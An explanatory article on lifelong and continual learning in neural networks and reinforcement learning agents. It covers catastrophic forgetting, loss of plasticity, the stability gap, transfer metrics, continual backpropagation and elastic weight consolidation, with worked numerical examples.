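# Hierarchical and lifelong learning: how agents adapt to change without forgetting

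## What is lifelong learning, and how is it measured?

Lifelong learning, or continual learning, means learning from a stream of changing tasks or data without losing what was learned earlier. Most machine-learning systems are instead trained on a fixed set of examples and released with their behaviour largely settled. This suits a problem that stays the same, such as the game of Go, but works less well for a household robot or a traffic controller, because homes and traffic change. Training the model further on new data is not enough, because neural networks tend to lose the ability to do old tasks as they learn new ones. Researchers have studied this failure, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

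A lifelong learner should build on what it has learned as well as avoid forgetting it. Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018), in *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a child learning basketball, who first learns to hold, throw and dribble the ball and later combines these skills into a lay-up. Hierarchical policies similarly use a higher level to choose among reusable skills and a lower level to carry them out. The paper also cites Mark Ring's work from the 1990s, which described an agent facing an endless sequence of tasks.

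### Weights, rewards and policies

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Given the pixels of a handwritten digit, the network returns a score for each of the ten possible digits. At first the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training measures the error on some examples as a single number, the loss, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is gradient descent, and in symbols it reads

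w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per weight) and η for the step size. After many thousands of such steps the network classifies digits well, including digits that were not in its training set.

A program learning to recognize digits can be trained on correct answers, but a program that controls a traffic light has none. It learns instead from reward, a number received after each action that measures how good the outcome was. This is called reinforcement learning, and the program is called the agent. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) uses the traffic light as an example. The states are the possible levels of occupancy in each lane, and the actions are the possible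 lengths of the green signal. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first reward counts as 8.1.

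Standard algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy, but Padakandla points out that the proofs assume the transition and reward functions never change. Under that assumption, an agent can stop learning once it finds the best policy. If traffic patterns then shift, for example, that policy may perform poorly.

### How an environment can change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general formulation, in which any part of the decision process may change over time: the states, the available actions, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent can observe. An agent would have nothing to learn from if these changed completely arbitrarily, so researchers assume the change has some structure.

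The most common assumption is abrupt change, in which the environment stays fixed between changepoints and changes suddenly at each one, as when a road closes. The main alternative is gradual change, such as wear in a robot's joints. Mathematically, the rate of gradual change is bounded, so the difference between the environment at two moments is smaller than some constant times the time between them.

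Conditions may also recur. A taxi meets the morning rush, the lunchtime lull and the evening rush every working day, and an agent that adapts greedily to each in turn will keep getting worse at handling the others. Khetarpal and colleagues argue that such an agent should instead weight each set of conditions by its expected share of the future. Memory is most directly useful when conditions recur. If the old conditions never return, an old skill is worth keeping only if it helps with something new.

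The review also classifies change by its cause. Change is passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, like the weather, and active if the agent's behaviour drives it, as when an agent sets its own practice tasks. Many real settings mix the two. For example, trading programs and drivers influence how those around them learn, but do not control it. The review describes this mixed case as the most realistic for many applications, but found that a clear majority of experiments up to that time used passive change.

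Whether something counts as change depends partly on what the agent can observe. Rush hour looks like a change in the environment to a traffic controller that can't observe the time of day, but it becomes part of a fixed, learnable pattern once the time is added to the controller's observations. Descriptions of experiments should therefore state what evidence the agent has. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists this as a separate axis, alongside what changes and how the change unfolds over time. An agent that succeeds when it can see the reward switch has not shown that it can detect a hidden change in what its actions do. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) draws the related conclusion that no single algorithm is likely to do well in every environment, and that researchers therefore need to state which kinds of environment theirs is for.

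Experimenters usually simplify the problem by dividing the stream into tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates this with a classic exercise that splits a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them one after another. The learner often receives task boundaries, which mark the end of each task and so a good time to protect what it has just learned, and task labels, which identify the current task and so which behaviour to use. According to *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), the vast majority of published algorithms assume hard boundaries fixed in advance.

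Task-free learning removes both kinds of help. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) was an early attempt, with experiments on recognising faces in television series and steering a small robot around obstacles as its surroundings changed. The agent may still look for its own boundaries, which need not match the experimenter's. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) presents FiUni, a method that processes a stream of language datasets batch by batch and either reuses or enlarges a set of trainable directions in the model, or adds a new set. FiUni enlarged its current set partway through a single dataset, SST-2, when the data became more varied, and created new sets when the stream moved to a sufficiently different dataset.

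An agent that receives no task labels can still be given goals. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that a person may still tell a task-free robot to fetch a cup. The paper's own target is stricter in another respect, because the agent should operate continuously, without the resets that undo its mistakes in most experiments.

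### Agents that never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a reinforcement-learning problem as continual if "the best agents never stop learning".

The precise definition of "stop" starts from a basis, which is a set of fixed ways of behaving. For a neural network, the natural basis is the set of all possible weight settings, each of which gives one fixed policy. A learning rule such as gradient descent selects a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history that could occur, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis from then on. An agent that never settles in this way is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. The problem is continual if every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

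The main example from Abel and colleagues uses ten decision processes that share states and actions but differ in transitions and rewards. At each step the environment has a 0.001 probability of switching to another process, and no observation reveals which one is active. The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. One version always moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards the newest evidence. The other shrank that step towards zero over time, which is the usual way to settle on an answer. The version with the constant step earned more reward on average over 250 runs. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, and the experiment is better read as an illustration of their definition than as a test of it.

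Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, the same problem can be continual relative to one basis and not relative to another. A chatbot with fixed weights has stopped learning if the basis consists of weight settings. But if the basis consists of policies that see only the latest question, the same chatbot keeps switching between them as the conversation grows. They argue that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because memory, computing power and the design of the network determine a sensible one.

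A second limitation, more important here, is that the definition does not require an agent to remember what it has learned. Lifelong learning requires this as well as continual adaptation. The constant-step learner in the example has one table of estimates and overwrites it after every switch, so it would have to relearn a process that it had already encountered many times.

### Stability and plasticity

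Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new, and stability is its ability to keep performing earlier tasks while it does so. Large changes to the weights help with the new task but risk harming performance on the old ones, and small changes do the reverse. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Catastrophic forgetting is a failure of stability. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) called the failure of plasticity, a model's inability to update its knowledge, "intransigence" and proposed measuring it alongside forgetting.

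A system can look stable without solving the problem, and Meinert and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- **Stop learning.** A network whose weights never change forgets nothing, and also learns nothing.
- **Store everything.** The system keeps all its past data and retrains on the whole of it whenever something new arrives. Storage grows without limit and computation grows faster. With 100 tasks of equal size, one pass over the full archive after each new task means 5,050 task-sized passes instead of 100.
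- **Train one model per task.** Each model is safe from the others, but the number of models grows with the number of tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues add that the system must then work out which task it is facing, and that separate models cannot share what they have learned.

These techniques are legitimate engineering when there are few tasks and storage is cheap, but it is cheating to present the results as evidence of lifelong learning. Meinert and colleagues therefore want agents to work within declared limits on storage, model size and computation.

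Stability does not require an agent to keep everything it has learned. If a road becomes one-way, a driver should abandon the old route. Even a useful skill may not be worth keeping forever. People who played tennis well in childhood often play badly decades later, and few would call that a defect in how they learn.

### Measuring what a learner keeps

The usual bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After finishing each task, the experimenter tests the model on all the tasks and enters the scores in a grid. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after training on task i. An invented case with three tasks might look like this:

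| Training completed | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | | |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Average performance is the mean of the last row: (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63.

Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after later training. For each task except the last, the change is the final score minus the score just after learning that task. With T tasks, backward transfer is the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) for i from 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1. In the three-task example, task 1 gives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and task 2 gives 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so backward transfer is −0.4. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value would mean that later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones.

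Forgetting is often defined as backward transfer with the sign reversed, which here gives 0.4. Some papers, including *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), instead measure it from the best earlier score. Both methods give the same result for the table. If the task 1 score had risen to 0.95 after training on task 2 before falling to 0.4, backward transfer would still be −0.4, but average forgetting would be 0.425. The same paper reports "negative backward transfer", for which lower values are better, so a reader comparing papers has to check the sign.

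Forward transfer is how much earlier learning helps with a later task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it using scores that belong in the blank cells of the table. They take the score on a task just before training on it begins and subtract the score of an untrained network. If an untrained network scores 0.1 on every task, and the learner scores 0.3 on task 2 and 0.2 on task 3 before starting each, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1. Forward transfer is their mean, 0.15.

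*Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measures the speed of learning instead. It compares an agent's average success rate during training with that of a fresh agent on the same task, and divides the gain by the largest gain possible. If the fresh agent averages 0.5 and the experienced one 0.6, forward transfer is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The comparison requires a separate training run for every task, which roughly doubles the computation. *CORA* (2021), another benchmark, therefore returned to scores from before training. An agent can do well on one measure and show no gain on the other, because experience may speed up learning without helping on the first attempt.

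No single metric is enough to judge a lifelong learner. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of 1,000 handwritten digits rotated by an angle specific to that task. After five passes over each task in turn, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 0.43 and backward transfer of −0.40. A set of 20 small networks, one per task, forgot nothing and so had backward transfer of zero, but its average accuracy was only 0.67. A single network trained on all the tasks shuffled together reached 0.89, which shows that the small networks learned less than the data allowed.

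A small backward transfer can also be misleading. When the ordinary network in the same experiment made one pass per task instead of five, its backward transfer was only −0.08. Its average accuracy was 0.53, and together the two figures imply that it had scored about 0.61 on each task when it first learned it, against about 0.81 with five passes. It forgot so little partly because it had not learned the tasks as well in the first place.

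Results also depend on when a model is tested. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested models after every update and found a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks fell sharply at the start of a new task and then recovered. Tests run only at the end of each task miss this drop. For a robot that must keep working while it learns, the low point may matter more than the final score.

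The metrics also assume clear boundaries between tasks. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that forgetting and forward transfer are not well defined when these boundaries blur, because there is no clear moment to record the "just learned" score. A lower score also does not always mean that the agent has lost a skill. Meinert and colleagues discuss agents that meet the same scene under conflicting goals. Such an agent may still have the right behaviour but fail to recognise that it applies.

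### Four levels of persistence

Researchers developed these measures for networks whose weights change, but systems built on large language models can also adapt while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what changes and how long the change lasts. It distinguishes four levels of persistence, with a frozen baseline at the bottom and three levels of continual learning above it.

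| Level | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; each query stands alone | No persistence |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions |
| Weight-changing | The system's own parameters, usually its weights | Across sessions |

A chatbot that picks up a user's preferred format from an earlier message is learning in context. If it saves that preference in a memory file and applies it next week, it is learning through storage. Both were in wide use by 2026, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues describe automatic weight changes after release as an area of active research. One system can learn at several of these levels, and what it learns may apply only to a single user or go into a shared model that serves everyone.

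In this scheme, "frozen" describes a whole system that carries nothing from one query to the next. In-context and storage-based systems also contain a model that is frozen in the common sense, meaning its weights do not change after release, but their behaviour can still drift as text accumulates around the model. At every level above the baseline, a safety test on the day of release covers only the system's starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new versions issued by the developer and one-off retraining requested by a user. Those also change a system after release, but only when someone decides to make the change.

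## Why do neural networks forget, and why do they stop learning?

Neural networks forget because the same weights serve many tasks, so changing them to learn a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Some networks also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. After a long run of tasks, they become slow to learn anything new and eventually do no better than much simpler models. Researchers modelling human memory documented the forgetting in 1989 and 1990, and the most thorough demonstration of the loss of plasticity dates from 2024.

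### The first experiments

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. It had 28 input units and 50 hidden units, according to Hetherington and Seidenberg, who re-examined the experiment. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result, and hidden units sit between the input and the output. The network first trained on 17 sums involving the number 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on 17 sums involving the number 2, without practicing the first set again.

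*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports how quickly the network forgot the first set of sums. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Accuracy was down to 1% after ten rounds and zero by round 15. Even accuracy on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, dropped at first.

People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar pair of lists, and its memory of the first list collapsed.

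Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that learned to reproduce patterns. Such a network recognises a pattern by reproducing it more accurately than an unfamiliar one. When Ratcliff presented patterns in sequence, the networks rapidly lost well-learned ones as they learned new ones, with significant losses after a single round. More learning did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied patterns from new ones, and sometimes made it worse, whereas people usually improve with study.

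Not every network forgets as completely as those in the early experiments. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that the outcome of the addition experiment depended heavily on the training procedure. French also describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which the interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from the same domain, provided the domain was regular enough. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned, so learning them required little change.

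### How one task overwrites another

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Given an input (x₁, x₂), it returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, where the input (1, 1) should give 2. Setting both weights to 1 solves it.

Task B also has a single example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0, but the model currently returns 1. Because x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error and its slope is zero. Gradient descent therefore lowers only w₁, and the weights end at (0, 1). The model now solves task B, but its output for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

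Forgetting in this case results from the training procedure rather than a lack of capacity. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, giving 2 for task A and 0 for task B, but training on task B alone cannot find them because task B's loss does not depend on w₂.

The same thing happens in networks with millions of weights, where each task has its own list of slopes. A small gradient step on task B changes the loss on task A by approximately

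−η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step on task B also lowers the loss on task A, so the new learning helps the old task. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and learning task B damages task A. In the two-weight model, suppose the first step on task B has moved the weights to (0.9, 1). With half the squared error as the loss, task A's slopes are now −0.1 and −0.1, and task B's are 0.9 and 0. The sum is −0.09, so the next step on task B will make task A worse.

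How strongly two tasks interfere depends on how much they overlap. Suppose task B instead required the input (1, −1) to give 1. Training on it from the weights (1, 1) would raise w₁ and lower w₂ by equal amounts, so the output for task A would stay at 2. Several early remedies tried to create a similar separation inside the network. French's method, for example, strengthened the most active hidden units for each pattern and weakened the rest, so that different patterns relied on different units. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns.

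However, French reports that networks with such sparse internal codes were worse at generalising to new examples. Overlap allows learning about one example to improve the response to a similar one, so removing it loses some of the benefit of using a single network.

Forgetting can also be more abrupt in a real network than in the two-weight model, where error rises smoothly as the weights move. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights would badly disrupt earlier learning.

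### What survives forgetting

A network that fails a test on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. In the two-weight model, training on task B left the output for task A at 1, halfway between the correct answer of 2 and the 0 that zero weights would give. Retraining on task A moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). Training on task B again moves them to (0, 1.5), and the output for task A falls only to 1.5. After another round of training on A and then B, that output is 1.75. Continuing to alternate gradually moves the weights toward (0, 2), which solves both tasks. This is one reason why mixing old examples into new training, called replay, can work so well.

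Hetherington and Seidenberg measured this effect in networks by timing how long they took to relearn old material. They found that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. French cautions that later work found cases where relearning was not quick, so the networks had lost more of what they had learned. A low test score does not distinguish the two cases, so an experimenter also needs to compare how long the network takes to relearn the task with how long a fresh network takes to learn it.

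French describes a similar difference in rats. Some rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They adjusted no faster to the second change than to the first, which suggests that the 8-second training had erased the earlier memory. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

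### Why reinforcement learning is harder

McCloskey and Cohen chose every example the network saw in the addition experiment, but in reinforcement learning the agent's policy determines much of its data. A delivery robot that once found a corridor blocked may stop going there and so never discover that it has reopened. Meinert and colleagues point out that poor exploration can restrict the evidence available for later learning.

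Forgetting one skill can lead an agent to forget others. If a robot forgets how to open doors, it can't reach the rooms behind them, so it stops practicing the tasks there and may forget those too. The data can also shift when the environment stays the same. For example, a robot that learns to walk falls less often, so it sees fewer examples of how to get up.

Experiments are harder to interpret for the same reason. An agent may improve slowly because its network learns badly or because its behaviour produces uninformative data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) note that results in reinforcement learning also vary more from run to run than results from networks trained on labelled examples. Researchers therefore need more runs, and even then the evidence is less definitive.

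### The stability gap

Some forgetting is temporary. In the stability gap, performance on old tasks drops when a new task begins and then recovers. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) shows that infrequent testing can understate this drop. The researchers split a collection of images into 20 tasks of five classes each and trained a network with replay from a small store of old images. After the last task, its average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy each earlier task reached after the network had learned it. When they tested after every update, these lows averaged 0.5%, which is worse than guessing. Testing only every 1,000 updates made the average appear to be 3.6%. In a separate experiment with rotated digits, the gap grew as the tasks became less alike.

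Limited storage does not explain the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes preliminary experiments in which the network kept training on all the data from every task so far, which amounts to perfect replay, and the gap still appeared. Better replay therefore cannot remove it completely.

The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose training now uses tasks A and B together, starting from the weights (1, 1) that solve task A. Task A initially has no error, so its slopes are zero and the first step follows task B alone. That step lowers w₁ and creates an error on task A, which only then starts to raise w₂. With a step size of 0.1, the output for task A falls to about 1.71 after eight steps, and it takes almost a hundred steps to return to within 0.01 of the correct value of 2. The weights finish close to (0, 2), and a test at that point would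 not detect the temporary drop.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in agents. They used two simple simulations in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each simulation had three tasks with the same physics and rewards, but each task encoded the four numbers describing the cart and pole differently. The agent also received a label for the current task. When a new task arrived, the agent trained on it and all earlier tasks, with equal amounts of data from each.

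The researchers tested four standard algorithms, with 50 runs of each, and measured performance every 15 steps early in each task. For all four, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or completely. This still happened when the researchers altered several training details, such as whether the agent kept its stored data when the task changed.

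Pusch and colleagues also checked whether the agent's performance had to drop on the way to its new weights. They took the weights from the end of one task and the end of the next, and tested policies on the straight line between them. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high on average along the whole line, even though it had dropped sharply during training. Similarly, in the two-weight model, every point on the line from (1, 1) to (0, 2) gives the correct answer to task A, but gradient descent doesn't follow that line.

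For the other two algorithms, performance also fell along the straight line, so a direct path without a drop does not always exist. The tasks were very simple and differed only in how the agent received its observations. Even so, the result matters for any machine that has to work while it learns, because access to all its old data would not guarantee steady performance. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* also warns that someone who controls the incoming data could trigger such drops deliberately.

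### When networks stop learning

A network forgets when it gets worse at tasks it learned earlier. Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn new tasks, and a network could in principle lose that ability entirely while retaining everything it had learned.

Psychologists noticed the effect in small networks around 2000, but Dohare and colleagues tested it far more systematically. Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes of 700 images each. They trained the network on a long series of tasks. In each task it had to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. The classes form about half a million possible pairs, so tasks rarely repeat.

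For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images for 250 passes, then classified 200 images it had not seen. Between tasks, the researchers reset only the two output units. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score on new tasks meant the network was getting worse at learning.

The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The decline occurred across a range of step sizes, each with 30 runs. With some step sizes, accuracy rose before it fell, so a short experiment could have suggested that the network was learning better with experience.

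A second test used a modern 18-layer network and 100 classes of images, which the researchers introduced five at a time. The network kept training on all the classes it had met, so forgetting was not the issue. Up to 40 classes, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After that, its earlier learning made it do worse, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

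### A robot on changing ground

Dohare and colleagues then used a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, called the ant. It received reward for moving forwards and penalties for large actions and strong contact forces. Every two million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2.00. The ant had to adjust how it walked each time.

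The ant learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm also used to train language models from human feedback. It walked well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse over the following changes. The average over 100 runs showed the same decline.

Part of the problem came from Adam, which PPO uses to set the size of each weight change. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and uses the second to scale down the first. With the usual settings, the second average changes more slowly, so a sudden large gradient can cause a very large change in the weights. Making the two averages change at the same speed helped considerably, but performance still declined after the first few friction changes.

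Even with constant friction, average performance under the standard settings rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues note that experiments of this kind typically stop at three million steps, which would have hidden the collapse. They attribute the collapse to forgetting, because the agent lost a good policy it had learned, and to loss of plasticity, because it could not learn another.

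### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the first task and the two-thousandth, but the weights are different. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for useful properties of the random starting weights that disappear during training. They studied this most closely on a sequence of up to 800 tasks, each of which rearranged the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Three changes accompanied the decline in learning.

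The first was a growing number of inactive units. Most of the networks used units that output zero whenever the sum of their weighted inputs is negative. If the weights drift until the sum is negative for every example, small changes to them don't change the output, so their slopes are zero and gradient descent stops updating them. In one version of the digit experiment, up to 25% of the units were inactive after 800 tasks. With Adam, the figure reached about 60% early in training.

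The weights also grew larger on average. Large weights can make the loss very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A step small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones, so learning slows down.

The third change was a loss of variety among the units. The researchers measured it by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent signals that a layer produces. The calculation finds the strength of each independent pattern in the layer's outputs, converts the strengths to shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and takes

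effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Three patterns of equal strength give an effective rank of 3. If one pattern has a share of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, the effective rank is only about 1.12. A layer with such a low effective rank may be adequate for the previous task but has few strong patterns to use in learning the next one.

This evidence does not settle why networks lose plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, left all three measures similar to those of ordinary training, yet the network lost more plasticity, so something else must have contributed. Dohare and colleagues also say they do not know which properties of the random starting weights matter most.

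*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes spectral collapse as the cause of loss of plasticity. The spectrum of a matrix is a set of numbers that describe how strongly it acts in different directions, and it collapses when most of them shrink towards zero. The researchers used 2,000 of the paired ImageNet tasks but, unlike in the original experiment, did not reset the output units between them. This is a fairer test of a lifelong learner, because the reset relied on knowing when each task began. Dohare and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and did not use the reset in their other experiments. By 2026, Meinert and colleagues were treating loss of plasticity as one of the two basic failures of a continual learner, alongside catastrophic forgetting.

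### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual method of calculating the slopes for gradient descent. The new version adds a small amount of random renewal, by regularly replacing a hidden unit that contributes little. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network makes a prediction, and gradient descent updates its weights as usual.
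2. The algorithm adds one to the age of every hidden unit.
3. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer. The new utility is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
4. In each layer, it counts the units older than a set age, multiplies the count by a very small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
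5. When the total exceeds one, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtracts one from the total.

Because the outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. It also has no utility at first, so without the minimum age the algorithm would immediately replace it again. Replacement is rare. In the experiment with 100 image classes, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 steps.

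Continual backpropagation kept its performance on the paired ImageNet tasks for all 5,000 tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. It therefore preserved some benefit from earlier learning as well as the ability to learn. It also removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test and left almost no inactive units.

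For the walking ant, the researchers combined continual backpropagation with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings. The combination largely maintained performance as the friction changed. L2 regularisation alone also helped a lot, but only with a penalty so strong that it kept the ant from finding better ways to walk.

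The paper's abstract claims that only methods which keep adding variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely, but its results are less clear-cut. On the paired ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. However, it did not fully prevent the decline on the rearranged digits or in one of the other simulated walkers. The evidence supports random renewal as the more reliable remedy, but not as the only one that can work. The claim that it works indefinitely is also a prediction, because the experiments covered a limited number of tasks.

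Loss of plasticity may matter little for a system that learns only a few tasks after its main training. Dohare and colleagues expected their method to help little in such cases, and in their test with 100 classes, earlier learning helped for the first 40. They did not test large language models, because repeated training runs would have cost too much in 2024. Their results apply most directly to smaller networks that keep learning for a very long time.

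Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting either, and could make it worse. Its utility score reflects only the data the network is currently processing, so a unit that matters only for an old task will score low and may be replaced. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that accounts for which units were useful in the past.

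## How can one network be trained to keep its old skills?

Two main methods protect old skills without adding new parts to a network. Regularisation penalises changes that would harm earlier tasks, and replay mixes examples of those tasks into the new training. Regularisation needs no old data, but replay has usually worked better, in the original tests and in most comparisons from 2025 and 2026.

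### Elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. A large network usually has many weight settings that solve the same task, so there is a good chance that a solution to the new task lies close to the old weights.

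The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that training is a search for the most probable weights w, given the data from an old task A and a new task B. If the two sets of data are independent, then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior from task A, which gives the probability of each weight setting after training on that task. This posterior contains all the information about task A that the learner needs, so the old data can be discarded.

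Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on w*, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so

log p(w | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)(wⱼ − wⱼ*)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, so a large Fᵢᵢ means even a small change to weight i would harm performance on task A.

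The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal, one per weight. Reversing the signs then gives the loss that the network minimises while it learns task B:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The derivation implies a λ of 1, but in practice researchers tune it. When training on a third task, they can use a separate penalty for each of the two old tasks or combine them into one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

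Estimating the diagonal takes little computation. The algorithm takes a sample of training examples, squares the slope of the log-probability for each weight, and averages the results. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate.

### What the diagonal leaves out

The two-weight model shows what this shortcut costs. The weights (1, 1) solve task A, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. Both weights affect that output equally, and if the model's errors have a variance of 1, every entry of F is 1. Task B requires the input (1, 0) to give 0, so its loss is ½w₁². With λ set to 1, diagonal EWC minimises

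½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), where the model returns 1.5 for task A instead of 2, and 0.5 for task B instead of 0. Without the penalty, it would have solved task B and missed task A by 1. EWC splits that error equally between the two tasks.

Changing λ doesn't help. Nothing in the loss moves w₂ away from 1, so the two errors always add up to 1. With λ at 9, for example, w₁ ends at 0.9, which almost preserves task A but leaves task B almost unlearned.

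With the full matrix, the penalty becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. Both the penalty and the loss on task B are zero at (0, 2), so training reaches that point and solves both tasks. The diagonal version records that each weight matters to task A, but not that raising one can make up for lowering the other, so it can miss a solution to both tasks.

The full matrix works perfectly here because this small model's loss is exactly quadratic. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so even the full matrix would be reliable only near the old weights.

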